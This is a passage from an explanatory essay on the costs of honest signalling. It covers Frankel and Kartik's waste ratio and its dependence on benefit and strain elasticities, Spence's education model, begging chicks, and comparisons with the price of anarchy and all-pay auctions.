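Every type wastes the same share. That share is two thirds when $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, and one third when $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$. It falls to 10 per cent only if the strain elasticity is nine times the benefit elasticity.

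Comparing two neighbouring types shows why the share stays constant. Let $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, and take a type whose reward is 90 and whose cost is 60. A type 1 per cent higher earns 2 per cent more, or about 1.8. Her extra action must cost about 1.8, so that the lower type has no reason to copy it. But she also finds the rest of her action 1 per cent cheaper, which saves her 0.6. Her total cost therefore rises by 1.2, which is 2 per cent of 60. Cost and reward both grow by 2 per cent, so their ratio does not change.

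A high benefit elasticity raises waste because it puts more of the reward on the last steps of the staircase, where an agent has to deter rivals much like herself. The steps from type 3 to type 4 carry 25 per cent of type 4's reward when $\beta = 1$ and 44 per cent when $\beta = 2$. A high strain elasticity lowers waste because it makes all the lower steps less of a strain for the agent than for the types they deter.

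The waste ratio depends only on the ratio of the two elasticities, which is useful because types rarely have a natural scale. If a researcher relabels types 4, 9 and 16 as 2, 3 and 4, both elasticities double and the waste ratio stays the same.

### Harder tests and higher stakes

Students give up sooner on a harder test, which reduces waste, but each unit of progress takes more effort, which increases it. The table shows how changing one feature of the textbook example at a time affects an agent of type 4.

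| Environment | Action | Cost | Reward | Waste ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V = \theta$, $C = a/\theta$ | 8 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Every action costs twice as much | 4 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Cost rises with the square of the action | 2.83 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Stakes double | 16 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

The observer learns from how much an agent spent, regardless of what the action is called. A new difficulty function changes which action corresponds to a given expense, but students must still spend the same amount to deter those just below them. This holds whether the test becomes harder throughout or only near the top.

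Doubling the stakes doubles what every type spends. Suppose both the rewards and the costs double. All payoffs then double, so nobody has a reason to act differently, and the waste ratio stays the same, but every type spends twice as much. Returning the difficulty to its original level changes actions but not the amount spent, by the previous argument.

Frankel and Kartik apply this to the American debate about college admissions tests. Some reformers want shorter and simpler tests to reduce stress, and some critics want harder ones to restore selectivity. Neither change would necessarily reduce the total resources students waste. A test that gave abler students a larger relative advantage would, because it would raise $\sigma$. Frankel and Kartik note that biologists have described animal signals of this kind, which natural selection has made easy for high-quality animals to produce and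 prohibitively hard for low-quality ones.

Lowering the stakes doesn't change the ratio, but it reduces the amount wasted in proportion, so a reformer who cares about students' lost hours still has a reason to do it. The model assumes that students differ in only one respect. If some are better at taking tests than others of equal ability, a score no longer identifies a single type, and Frankel and Kartik warn that the invariance to difficulty could then fail.

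Like the least-cost level of education in Spence's example, the waste ratio depends on which types are possible, not on how common they are. Suppose almost all agents in the textbook example are very close to type 4, with only a tiny chance of any other type. An agent of type 4 still wastes half of her reward, though she would waste nothing if the observer were certain of her type.

### Elasticities that vary between types

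In most environments the two elasticities are different for different types. Write them as $\tilde\beta$ and $\tilde\sigma$, and let $r = \tilde\beta/(\tilde\beta+\tilde\sigma)$ be the value of the simple formula at each type. Differentiating $B/S$ shows that

$$\frac{B'}{S} = r\left(\frac{B}{S}\right)'.$$

Substituting this into the general formula gives

$$W(\theta) = \int_0^\theta r(t)\,dG_\theta(t), \qquad G_\theta(t) = \frac{B(t)\,S(\theta)}{B(\theta)\,S(t)}.$$

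$G_\theta$ rises from 0 to 1 as $t$ goes from 0 to $\theta$, so the waste ratio of type $\theta$ is a weighted average of the simple formula over all the types below it, with weights given by $G_\theta$.

Waste is therefore constant across types if $\tilde\beta/\tilde\sigma$ is constant. The converse holds when costs are multiplicative. If $W(\theta)$ equals a constant $k$, then $k\,B(\theta)/S(\theta)$ equals the integral of $B'/S$ up to $\theta$. Differentiating both sides gives $k = \tilde\beta(\theta)/(\tilde\beta(\theta)+\tilde\sigma(\theta))$ at every type, so $\tilde\beta/\tilde\sigma$ is constant.

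Waste can be constant across types even when the elasticities vary, as long as their ratio is constant. With $B(\theta) = e^\theta - 1$ and $S(\theta) = 1/(e^\theta - 1)$, for example, both elasticities rise with $\theta$ but are always equal, and every type wastes half. Relabelling each type as $e^\theta - 1$ gives the textbook example. Any environment with multiplicative costs and constant waste is an isoelastic one with its types relabelled.

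If $\tilde\beta/\tilde\sigma$ rises with type, waste cannot fall with type, and if $\tilde\beta/\tilde\sigma$ falls, waste cannot rise. Frankel and Kartik illustrate a rising ratio with the benefit $B(\theta) = e^\theta - 1$ and the textbook strain $S(\theta) = 1/\theta$. The waste ratio is then close to 50 per cent for the lowest types, 58 per cent for type 1, 81 per cent for type 5 and 90 per cent for type 10.

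Spence's workers provide an example in the other direction. Suppose their productivities fill the whole range from 1 to 2, a worker of productivity $\theta$ can acquire $y$ units of education at a cost of $y/\theta$, and wages equal productivity. The least productive worker now earns 1 without any education, so the reward for signalling is $\theta - 1$. In the separating equilibrium a worker acquires $(\theta^2-1)/2$ units of education, and her waste ratio is

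$$W = \frac{\theta+1}{2\theta}.$$

The most able workers acquire 1.5 units at a cost of 0.75 and so waste 75 per cent of their wage gain. With only two types, they needed 1 unit at a cost of 0.5, but the workers in between make it more costly to stand out. A worker of productivity 1.1 wastes 95 per cent of her small gain, because the rivals she has to deter can acquire education at almost the same cost as she can.

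The constant one half therefore depends both on the cost function $y/\theta$ and on the range of types starting at zero, where the reward is zero and any signal has infinite cost. If productivities started at 1 and had no upper limit, the formula $(\theta+1)/(2\theta)$ would approach one half only for the highest types.

### Comparing environments and bounding the waste

Even without constant elasticities, a higher benefit elasticity and a lower strain elasticity both increase the waste ratio. More precisely, suppose two environments have multiplicative costs, and for every type below $\theta$, the second environment's benefit elasticity is at least as high as the first's and its strain elasticity is no higher. Then the waste ratio of type $\theta$ is at least as high in the second environment.

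The weighted average suggests this result but does not prove it, because the weights also change from one environment to the other. Frankel and Kartik instead follow the waste ratio from type to type, using

$$\theta\,W'(\theta) = \tilde\beta(\theta)\,(1 - W(\theta)) - \tilde\sigma(\theta)\,W(\theta).$$

For a given level of waste, the right side is larger when $\tilde\beta$ is larger or $\tilde\sigma$ is smaller, so waste in the second environment is never lower than in the first. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since doubling both elasticities in an isoelastic environment leaves waste unchanged.

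The weighted average gives bounds on the waste when an analyst knows the elasticities only roughly. Suppose the reward is $V(\theta) = \theta^2$, so that $\tilde\beta = 2$, but the strain elasticity could be anywhere between 1 and 3 and might differ from type to type. Every term in the average then lies between $2/(2+3)$ and $2/(2+1)$, so each type wastes between 40 and 67 per cent of its reward.

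These bounds would make the measure usable with imperfect data, although the range is wide. They also show that an analyst needs to know how fast the cost of a signal falls with ability. People's spending on signals does not reveal this directly, because each type takes a different action.

### When ability helps more at some levels than at others

With multiplicative costs, ability reduces the cost of every action by the same proportion. If an able student can pass an easy exam with half the effort of a weaker student, she can also pass a hard one with half the effort. Frankel and Kartik give two examples without this property, and in both the waste ratio depends on the stakes.

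In the first, the benefit is $V = s\theta$ and the cost is

$$C(a, \theta) = \frac{a^2}{\theta + a}.$$

This cost is roughly $a^2/\theta$ for small actions, which gives higher types the usual advantage, but it is close to $a$ for large actions, whatever the type. Higher stakes increase waste because they lead agents to take larger actions, where ability hardly reduces the cost. In equilibrium type $\theta$ chooses $a = \zeta\theta$, where $\zeta$ solves $\zeta^2(2+\zeta)/(1+\zeta)^2 = s$, and the waste ratio is $(1+\zeta)/(2+\zeta)$.

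In the second example the benefit is the same, but the cost is

$$C(a, \theta) = \frac{a^2}{\theta} + \frac{a^3}{\theta^2}.$$

The second term dominates for large actions and falls faster with type than the first, so ability now helps most when the stakes are high. Type $\theta$ chooses $a = c\theta$, where $c$ solves $2c^2 + 3c^3 = s$, and the waste ratio is $(1+c)/(2+3c)$.

| Stakes $s$ | Ability helps less with large actions | Ability helps more with large actions |
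|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 46% |
| 1 | 69% | 43% |
| 10 | 92% | 39% |
| 100 | 99% | 36% |

In the first example, waste ranges from one half to nearly the whole reward, and in the second, from one third to one half. Whatever the percentage, it is still the same for all types.

The formula $\beta/(\beta+\sigma)$ still holds in both examples if $\sigma$ is the strain elasticity at the actions agents take. With stakes of 1 in the first example, $\sigma$ is about 0.445, so the formula gives $1/(1+0.445)$, or about 69 per cent. But this elasticity is no longer a fixed feature of the environment, so an analyst would have to solve for the equilibrium before calculating it.

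The examples also show that the claim about harder tests does not always hold. Doubling the cost of every action has the same effect on incentives as halving the stakes, so a uniformly costlier test would reduce waste in the first example and increase it in the second. Whether difficulty is irrelevant in practice depends on whether ability helps equally at every level, which may well vary between signals.

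### Begging chicks and earlier measurements

Biologists asked how costly an honest signal must be well before economists had a general answer. A parent bird cannot see exactly how hungry a chick is, and the chick wants more food than is best for the parent. Begging can convey the chick's need honestly if it is costly. Nöldeke and Samuelson (1999) showed in *How costly is the honest signaling of need?* that the chick's signalling cost is proportional to the fitness the parent loses by feeding the chick. The ratio depends only on how closely parent and chick are related.

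In *One problem, too many solutions* (2019), Számadó, Czégel and Zachar write this factor as $1/\gamma - \psi$, where $\gamma$ is the parent's relatedness to its offspring and $\psi$ is the relatedness between siblings. When both are one half, the factor is 1.5. The parent's loss here is the fitness it gives up by providing more food than the least needy chick would get.

This formula resembles the waste ratio, but it compares the signaller's cost with somebody else's loss, so the two measures can behave quite differently. Számadó and colleagues use an example in which a chick in condition $c$ that receives $z$ units of food has a fitness of $1 - e^{-cz}$, and each unit costs the parent 0.08. Suppose conditions range from 0.5 to 3, with the chicks in the worst condition needing the most food. A chick's cost is always 1.5 times the parent's loss, but the cost as a share of the chick's own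 gain from the extra food is 56 per cent at $c = 2$, 47 per cent at $c = 1$ and 53 per cent at $c = 0.5$.

Nöldeke and Samuelson's result requires that the cost of begging not depend on the chick's condition. Számadó and colleagues drop this assumption and find infinitely many cost functions that keep begging honest. Under one of them, the cost is a fixed share of the chick's own gain, $1 - \gamma\psi$ (75 per cent for full siblings), so every chick has the same waste ratio. Under others, some chicks have a negative signalling cost.

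This is consistent with Frankel and Kartik's model. They take a cost function as given and find its unique separating equilibrium, while Számadó and colleagues ask which cost functions are compatible with honesty. If the cost function is unknown, theory alone does little to restrict the cost of honest signals.

Bergstrom, Szamado and Lachmann (2002) had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Separating equilibria in continuous signalling games*. They found that such games can have low-cost separating equilibria even when the signaller and the receiver have conflicting interests, so honesty does not require wasteful signals. The waste formula is consistent with this because, for any given benefit elasticity, the waste ratio can take any value strictly between 0 and 1, depending on the strain elasticity.

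*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* goes further and allows equilibrium costs of zero or less. A signal with a negative cost benefits the sender whatever the receiver does. Frankel and Kartik rule this out by assuming that doing nothing is the least costly action for every type.

Their formula covers one earlier result in economics. In 2009 Hoppe, Moldovanu and Sela studied people who signal to attract better partners, and found that signalling wasted exactly half of the total output. If the two sides of the market are alike, a person of type $\theta$ whom others take for type $\hat\theta$ has a payoff of $\theta\hat\theta - a$. All types find the signal equally costly, but higher types value reputation more. Dividing the payoff by $\theta$ does not change anyone's choices and gives $\hat\theta - a/\theta$, which is the textbook example, whose waste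 ratio is one half.

### Signals that people would send anyway

Assuming that everyone would prefer to do nothing is reasonable for a pointless test, but less so for education or clothes. Richer people would buy more expensive clothes even if nobody were watching. In such cases, a sender's bliss point, the action they would choose if everybody already knew their type, rises with type. In *Pervasive signaling*, Bernheim and Bodoh-Creed (2023) study how total waste changes for these senders as the number of visible actions grows, for example because of social media.

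In their main example a sender of type $t$, between 0 and 1, takes $N$ visible actions. Her reward equals her perceived type, and each action $a$ costs her $(a-t)^2$, so her bliss point is $t$. If she chooses the same level for all $N$ actions, the equilibrium condition is

$$A'(t) = \frac{1}{2N\,(A(t) - t)}.$$

Actions have to rise as fast as bliss points, so $A'$ approaches 1 and the gap $A(t) - t$ approaches $1/(2N)$, which it never exceeds. The total cost is $N$ times the square of the gap, so it is at most $1/(4N)$. This limit is 0.25 with one action and 0.01 with 25. To pretend to be a higher type, the sender must depart from her own tastes in every action, so a small exaggeration by each type is enough to deter the type below.

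Waste does not shrink if everybody has the same bliss point. In another of their examples, the bliss point is zero for all types and each action costs $a^2/(t+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. As $N$ grows, each action shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so the total cost stays the same. This is what Frankel and Kartik's theorem implies, because a sender who takes the same action $N$ times bears a cost of $N a^2/(t+\gamma)$, which is a multiplicative cost with the difficulty multiplied by $N$.

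Some equilibria remain wasteful even when bliss points differ. In the main example, a sender could choose her bliss point for all actions but one and signal only through the last. The waste is then as large as with a single action, however large $N$ is. Bernheim and Bodoh-Creed exclude such equilibria with a belief restriction weaker than the intuitive criterion. An observer who sees an unexpected set of actions must not attribute it to a type that would have preferred to choose its bliss point and receive the worst possible reputation. Total waste in every remaining separating equilibrium is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt N$.

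More visibility may also bring a larger audience and so raise the rewards of a good reputation, but waste still vanishes if these rewards grow slowly enough with audience size. Stakes and difficulty are therefore irrelevant for signals that nobody would choose for their own sake. Where people's tastes already differ by type, making actions harder to fake can reduce the waste, and with enough visible actions almost none is left.

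## How the waste ratio differs from the price of anarchy

In a footnote, Frankel and Kartik call the waste ratio analogous to the price of anarchy and name two differences. Research on the price of anarchy generally bounds the loss in the worst of many equilibria, whereas Frankel and Kartik calculate the exact loss in one. The Bayesian price of anarchy also typically averages over types, whereas they give a separate figure for each type. The two measures also have different zero points and require different knowledge of the environment, which the footnote doesn't mention.

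The waste ratio $W$ measures the share lost, while the price of anarchy for welfare measures the share kept, so the price of anarchy should be compared with $1 - W$.

### The separating equilibrium or the worst one

A figure for one equilibrium is useful only if we have some reason to expect that equilibrium. Frankel and Kartik rely on arguments like Cho and Sobel's, whose D1 test selects the least-cost separating outcome. They also acknowledge the objections in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games* and note that equilibria in which some types choose the same action can waste less.

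Cho and Sobel's theorem covers finitely many types, while the waste formula assumes a continuum. In the textbook example, where $V = \theta$ and $C = a/\theta$, the waste with finitely many types approaches the formula's value as the gaps between types shrink. If the only types are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, type 1 can separate with a tiny action, because type 0 finds any action infinitely costly. Types 2, 3 and 4 then need actions of about 1, 3 and 6 to deter the type just below them. Type 4 bears a cost of $6/4 = 1.5$, or 37.5 per cent of her reward. If the types are only 0.1 apart, she wastes about 49 per cent, close to the formula's 50 per cent.

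The argument for separation does not work in every signalling game. Cho and Sobel discuss a monopolist that raises its output to convince a potential rival that the monopolist's costs are low. At high outputs, a low-cost firm may no longer have the signalling advantage that their theorem requires. They report that in one such example, only a pooling equilibrium survives D1, and the monopolist prefers it to every separating equilibrium. Frankel and Kartik exclude such cases by assuming that higher types have lower marginal costs at every action.

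Even with this assumption, other refinements can select a different equilibrium. In Spence's example with two types, Zeng's criterion selects separation if more than half of the workers are less able, and pooling at zero education otherwise. An able worker would then waste half of her gain if 51 per cent of workers were less able, and nothing if 49 per cent were. Undefeated equilibrium, which Schmidt and Buell's experiment favoured, makes the same switch.

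A worst-case guarantee needs no such selection, but it may be far below what players achieve, partly because the proof may be loose. For example, the smoothness bound of 63.2 per cent for first-price auctions is loose when values are independent. Even an exact worst case can be much worse than the case at hand. Jin and Lu's exact figure of 86.5 per cent allows for a loss of 13.5 per cent, but an analyst who knows that all bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution should expect no loss.

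Sometimes the separating equilibrium is the worst one. Suppose types in the textbook example are uniform between 0 and 1, and a sender's reward is the average type that the observer expects from her action. The average reward is $1/2$ in every equilibrium, because the observer's beliefs are right on average. If nobody signals, average welfare is $1/2$, the optimum. If all types separate, each sender wastes half of her reward and average welfare is $1/4$.

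To see that no equilibrium is worse, let $R(\theta)$ be the reward of type $\theta$ and $U(\theta)$ her payoff. Multiplying her payoff by $\theta$ gives $\theta R - a$, which is the payoff of a buyer who values each unit of reward at $\theta$ and pays $a$. As $\theta$ rises, the highest attainable value of $\theta R - a$ rises at the rate $R(\theta)$, starting from zero. Therefore

$$\theta\,U(\theta) = \int_0^\theta R(t)\,dt,$$

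so each type's payoff is the average reward of all the types below her. Averaging these payoffs over all types gives

$$E[U] = \int_0^1 R(t)\,\ln\frac{1}{t}\,dt.$$

The weight $\ln(1/t)$ is larger for lower types. If a group of neighbouring types pool, they all receive the group's average reward, which raises welfare by moving reward from the higher types in the group to the lower ones. The price of anarchy in this example is $1/2$, the same as the share that each type keeps in the separating equilibrium, and the price of stability is 1.

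Whether the separating equilibrium is the worst one depends on the distribution of types. If types are common below some level and rare above it, pooling types from both sides of that level can produce slightly less welfare than separating them. In Spence's two-type example, the least-cost separating equilibrium is also not the worst one.

### Type by type or on average

To compare the waste ratio with an ex-ante measure, divide the expected signalling cost by the expected reward. A type's cost is her waste ratio times her reward, so

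$$\frac{E[C]}{E[V]} = \frac{E\big[W(\theta)\,V(\theta)\big]}{E\big[V(\theta)\big]}.$$

Ex-ante waste is thus an average of the types' waste ratios, weighted by each type's reward and frequency. If $W$ is the same for every type, ex-ante waste equals $W$ whatever the weights. This is why Frankel and Kartik say the distinction between pointwise and ex-ante measures does not matter in isoelastic environments.

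It does matter when waste varies. For a worked illustration, let $V = \theta + \theta^2$ and $C = a/\theta$, with types uniform between 0 and 1. The equilibrium condition is $A'(\theta)/\theta = 1 + 2\theta$, so $A(\theta) = \theta^2/2 + 2\theta^3/3$. Dividing by $\theta$ gives the cost, and dividing the cost by the reward gives

$$W(\theta) = \frac{\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{3}\theta}{1+\theta} = \frac{2}{3} - \frac{1}{6(1+\theta)}.$$

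Higher types waste a larger share, because the $\theta^2$ term makes the reward rise more steeply at the top.

| Type | Reward | Cost | Waste ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.313 | 0.167 | 53.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.417 | 55.6% |
| 0.75 | 1.313 | 0.750 | 57.1% |
| 1.00 | 2.000 | 1.167 | 58.3% |

The plain average of the waste ratios is $\frac{2}{3} - \frac{1}{6}\ln 2$, or about 0.551. The expected cost is $17/36$ and the expected reward is $5/6$, so ex-ante waste is $17/30$, or about 0.567. This is higher because the types with the largest rewards also waste the largest shares of them. The highest type's waste ratio is $7/12$, or about 0.583.

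These figures are close together, but the two kinds of average can differ much more, as they can in auctions. *Prophet Inequalities via the Expected Competitive Ratio* (Ezra, Leonardi and colleagues, 2022) compares a decision-maker who sees boxes one at a time, and must take or reject each before seeing the next, with a prophet who knows what every box holds. In one version of the paper's examples, the first box always holds 1, while the second holds 100 one time in ten and 0.01 otherwise. If the decision-maker always takes the first box, she gets about 90 per cent of the prophet's prize when the percentage is calculated for each draw and then averaged. But her expected prize is 1 and the prophet's is 10.9, so the ratio of expectations is only about 9 per cent.

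The ranking can also reverse. Suppose the second box holds 12 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, and the decision-maker always waits for it. Her expected prize is 1.2 and the prophet's is 2.1, a ratio of 57 per cent, even though she gets nothing nine times out of ten.

Ezra and colleagues prove that the two measures give guarantees within a constant factor of each other if the decision-maker may use a different rule for each measure. The result holds for any restriction on which boxes she may take together, as long as every subset of a permitted set is also permitted. But players in an equilibrium do not adapt their behaviour to an analyst's choice of measure, so the result does not imply that ex-ante waste is close to the plain average.

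*Average-case Approximation Ratio of Scheduling without Payments* (2017) notes that research on mechanisms for players with private types normally uses the ratio of expectations. But some versions of the price of anarchy do not average over types, which makes them closer to the waste ratio. *Price of Anarchy of Simple Auctions with Interdependent Values* (2020) defines two such versions, ex-post and Nash, alongside the Bayesian one. In an ex-post equilibrium, no bidder would want to change her bid even after learning everybody's private information. Both versions still measure only the worst case.

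A type's waste ratio also depends less on chance than any figure for one bidder's type in an auction. A bidder who knows her own value still does not know whether she will win, whereas the basic signalling model has only one sender, and her type determines both her cost and her reward.

Giving a separate figure for each type also avoids the need for a common unit of payoff. Multiplying one type's reward and cost by 10 leaves its behaviour and waste ratio unchanged but raises its weight in the ex-ante average tenfold. In the illustration with $V = \theta + \theta^2$, dividing each type's payoffs by its reward would give all types equal weight and lower ex-ante waste from 0.567 to 0.551. Ex-ante waste is therefore meaningful only if a unit of payoff counts equally for every type. The price of anarchy requires the same assumption whenever it adds up different players' payoffs.

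### Where each measure puts zero

Adding 10 to every payoff brings the price of anarchy for welfare closer to 1 but leaves the waste ratio unchanged, because the waste ratio's denominator subtracts the opt-out payoff.

Apt and Schäfer (2011) point out in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* that multiplying all payoffs by a positive number leaves the price of anarchy and the price of stability unchanged, but adding a constant does not. They propose a measure that neither operation changes, the selfishness level, which is the smallest share of total welfare that one must add to each player's payoff to make a social optimum an equilibrium.

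Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The only equilibrium has welfare 2 and the optimum has welfare 4, so the price of anarchy is $1/2$. If each player also receives a share $\alpha$ of total welfare, neither gains by defecting alone when

$$2 + 4\alpha \ge 3 + 3\alpha,$$

so the selfishness level is 1. Adding 10 to every payoff raises the price of anarchy to $22/24$, or about 0.92. The condition becomes $12 + 24\alpha \ge 13 + 23\alpha$, and the selfishness level is still 1.

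The selfishness level cannot replace the price of anarchy because it measures how much players would have to care about total welfare, not how much welfare they lose. Apt and Schäfer show that for any positive selfishness level and any price of stability worse than 1, some game has both.

Some conventions rule out meaningless ratios without settling where zero should be. *The Power of Signaling and its Intrinsic Connection to the Price of Anarchy* (2020) requires payoffs to be non-negative in games where players maximise them, so that the ratio lies between 0 and 1. Without this rule, subtracting 1.5 from every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma would give a ratio of $-1$. But the rule permits both the original game and the version with 10 added to every payoff, and their ratios are very different.

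Spence's example seems much more wasteful by the waste ratio than by the price of anarchy because the two measures set zero at different points. In the least-cost separating equilibrium, able workers waste half of their gain from being recognised. With equal numbers of each type, average welfare falls by only a sixth, from 1.5 to 1.25 per worker. The loss is $1/4$ per worker in both calculations. The waste ratio compares it with the average gain over opting out, which is $1/2$, while the price of anarchy compares it with the whole average output of $3/2$, including the 1 that any worker can earn without education.

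One could also subtract the opt-out payoffs from both totals in the price of anarchy. The least-cost separating equilibrium would then achieve 50 per cent of the possible gain instead of 83 per cent of the optimal welfare. The costliest one would achieve none of the gain, instead of 67 per cent of the optimal welfare, because it leaves every worker with exactly what she could earn by opting out. With this baseline, the price of anarchy in Spence's example would be 0 for any mix of workers.

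This correction would make no difference in the auctions discussed earlier. A bidder who stays out gets nothing, and an unsold object is worth nothing to the seller, so welfare is already zero when no trade takes place.

### What an analyst must know about the environment

The 86.5 per cent guarantee for first-price auctions holds for any number of bidders and any independent distributions of their values. To calculate a waste ratio, an analyst needs to know how rewards rise with perceived type, how signalling costs fall with true type and which types are possible, but not how common each type is. Frankel and Kartik note that this holds even if costs are not multiplicative.

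Ex-ante waste depends on the distribution of types unless every type wastes the same share. In the illustration with $V = \theta + \theta^2$, changing the density from uniform to $2\theta$ makes higher types more common. Each type's waste ratio stays the same, but ex-ante waste rises from $17/30$ to $4/7$, or about 0.571. As the distribution concentrates near type 1, ex-ante waste approaches $7/12$. It cannot exceed $7/12$, because it is a weighted average of the types' waste ratios and $7/12$ is the highest of them. The worst case over priors, which the Bayesian price of anarchy also takes, is therefore the highest waste ratio of any type.

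The waste ratio has no universal upper bound below 1, because $\beta/(\beta+\sigma)$ approaches 1 as the benefit elasticity grows relative to the strain elasticity. The price of anarchy has no universal upper bound either, but it does have bounds for particular classes of games, such as $4/3$ for selfish routing with affine delays. Similarly, in signalling games with multiplicative costs, if the benefit elasticity is never more than $k$ times the strain elasticity, every type wastes at most $k/(1+k)$ of her reward. This bound is half for $k = 1$ and 90 per cent for $k = 9$.

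Competition for a prize can produce very high elasticities. Frankel and Kartik consider a tournament in which $N$ candidates signal their ability and the one who appears ablest wins. A candidate's expected reward is the value of the prize times her chance of being the ablest. If types are uniform between 0 and 1, this chance is $\theta^{N-1}$, so the benefit elasticity is $N-1$. With a strain elasticity of 1, every type wastes

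$$W = \frac{N-1}{N}$$

of her expected reward, or 50 per cent with two candidates, 90 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with a hundred. The waste ratio is still a figure for each type, but in a tournament it averages over the rivals' types, because a candidate pays for her signal whether or not she wins.

The type distribution affects waste here because it changes the rewards. Suppose the probability that a rival's type is below $\theta$ is $\theta^3$ instead of $\theta$, so that able candidates are more common. With two candidates, the benefit elasticity rises from 1 to 3, and each type wastes 75 per cent instead of 50. Frankel and Kartik prove that more candidates or fewer prizes increase waste in general. If the candidates draw their types from the same distribution and have the same costs and prize value, then for any fixed number of prizes, waste approaches 100 per cent as the number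 of candidates grows.

The measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Worst case over | Average over | Loss | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of anarchy | Equilibria, and all games in a class | Players' random choices | Welfare below the optimum, or cost above it | Total welfare or cost at the optimum |
| Price of stability | All games in a class, using the best equilibrium of each | Players' random choices | Welfare below the optimum, or cost above it | Total welfare or cost at the optimum |
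| Bayesian price of anarchy | Equilibria and priors | Types and random choices | Expected welfare below the expected optimum | Expected welfare under a planner who knows all types |
| Waste ratio | Nothing | Nothing, except rivals' types in a tournament | One type's signalling cost | That type's gain from costless proof over opting out |
| Ex-ante waste | Nothing | Types, weighted by their rewards | Expected signalling cost | Expected gain from costless proof over opting out |

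## Payments that are transfers and costs that are burned

The price of anarchy for auctions counts bidders' payments as income to the seller, while the waste ratio counts signallers' spending as a loss. This difference can matter more than any other. In an all-pay auction, where the highest bidder wins but everyone pays their own bid, the same equilibrium can be fully efficient by the first measure and almost entirely wasteful by the second.

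### One auction, two verdicts

Take $N$ bidders whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In the symmetric equilibrium each bids $b(v)$, which rises with her value $v$. A bidder with value $v$ who bids as if her value were $z$ wins with probability $z^{N-1}$ and pays $b(z)$ in any case, so her expected payoff is $v z^{N-1} - b(z)$. In equilibrium this is highest at $z = v$, which requires $b'(v) = (N-1)v^{N-1}$. Since a bidder with value 0 bids nothing,

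$$b(v) = \frac{N-1}{N}\,v^N.$$

The bidder with the highest value always wins, so if a seller receives the bids, welfare is optimal and averages $N/(N+1)$. The average bid is $(N-1)/(N(N+1))$, so the bids add up to $(N-1)/(N+1)$. If the bids are hours of useless work, this total is lost, which is $(N-1)/N$ of the optimal welfare.

| Bidders | Optimal welfare | Total bids | Share of optimum if a seller receives the bids | Share of optimum if nobody does |
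|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.818 | 100% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 100% | 1% |

A bidder with value $v$ has an expected reward of $v \cdot v^{N-1} = v^N$, so every type spends the same share of its expected reward. This gap therefore does not come from averaging over types.

The smoothness proof that all-pay auctions achieve at least half of the optimal welfare gives no useful bound when nobody receives the bids. Without the step that adds revenue back, it shows only that the bidders' payoffs total at least $\frac{1}{2}\text{Opt} - R$, where $R$ is the sum of the bids. In the example, this bound is zero with two bidders and negative with more.

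No proof can guarantee a positive share of the optimal welfare in an all-pay auction when bids are burned. Suppose two bidders both value the object at 1 and know it. In equilibrium, each draws her bid uniformly between 0 and 1. A bid of $x$ wins with probability $x$ and costs $x$, so every bid has an expected payoff of zero. The bids add up to 1 on average, which is the full value of the object. If they are burned, expected welfare is 0, and so is the price of anarchy.

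### Signallers as bidders

The share $(N-1)/N$ is also the waste ratio in a signalling tournament with uniform types and a strain elasticity of 1. Frankel and Kartik explain why. When costs are multiplicative and the stakes are 1, an agent of type $\theta$ who passes for type $\hat\theta$ has a payoff of $B(\hat\theta) - D(A(\hat\theta))\,S(\theta)$. Dividing by her strain $S(\theta)$ does not affect her choice, and gives

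$$\frac{1}{S(\theta)}\,B(\hat\theta) - D(A(\hat\theta)).$$

If rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this is the payoff of a bidder in an all-pay auction who values the object at $1/S(\theta)$, bids $D(A(\hat\theta))$ and wins with probability $B(\hat\theta)$. An agent who finds signalling easy behaves like a bidder with a high value. Dividing by $S(\theta)$ changes her cost and her reward by the same factor, so her waste ratio is the share of her expected reward that she bids.

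Auction theory supplies a simple formula for that share. By Myerson's revenue equivalence theorem, a bidder's expected payment depends only on how her chance of winning varies with her value, provided that a bidder with the lowest value expects nothing. She therefore pays as much on average in an all-pay auction as in a second-price auction, where she pays only if she wins, and then pays the highest value among her rivals. If $v$ is her value and $Y$ is the highest value among her rivals, then

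$$W = \frac{E[\,Y \mid Y < v\,]}{v}.$$

A bidder's waste ratio is the value she expects the runner-up to have when she wins, divided by her own value. With five bidders and uniform values, a winner with a value of 0.8 expects the highest value among her four rivals to be 0.64, so her waste ratio is 80 per cent.

The formula also works in a game with only one signaller, where the runner-up is imaginary. In Spence's example, workers have productivities between 1 and 2, and a worker of productivity $\theta$ can acquire $y$ units of education at a cost of $y/\theta$. Her value as a bidder is $\theta$, and her reward, $\theta - 1$, equals the probability that a number drawn uniformly between 1 and 2 falls below $\theta$. That number serves as the runner-up's value. When it is below $\theta$, it averages $(\theta+1)/2$, and dividing this average by $\theta$ gives the waste ratio found earlier,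 $(\theta+1)/(2\theta)$. A worker of productivity 1.1 wastes 95 per cent of her reward because her imaginary runner-up averages 1.05.

### More rivals and fewer prizes

In a tournament the runner-up is real. Frankel and Kartik's result that waste rises with the number of candidates follows from the benefit elasticity. If $F$ is the distribution of types and $f$ its density, a candidate for a single prize wins with probability $F(\theta)^{N-1}$, so her benefit elasticity is

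$$\tilde\beta(\theta) = (N-1)\,\frac{\theta f(\theta)}{F(\theta)}.$$

It grows in proportion to the number of rivals. With uniform types, one more rival halves type 0.5's chance of winning but cuts type 0.9's by only a tenth. The reward therefore rises more steeply with perceived ability, which makes it more tempting to imitate a higher type.

Extra prizes have the opposite effect on the waste ratio. Suppose three candidates have uniform types and a strain of $1/\theta$. With one prize, every type wastes two thirds of her expected reward. With two prizes, type $\theta$ wins with probability $1-(1-\theta)^2$, and the general formula gives

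$$W(\theta) = \frac{3-2\theta}{3(2-\theta)},$$

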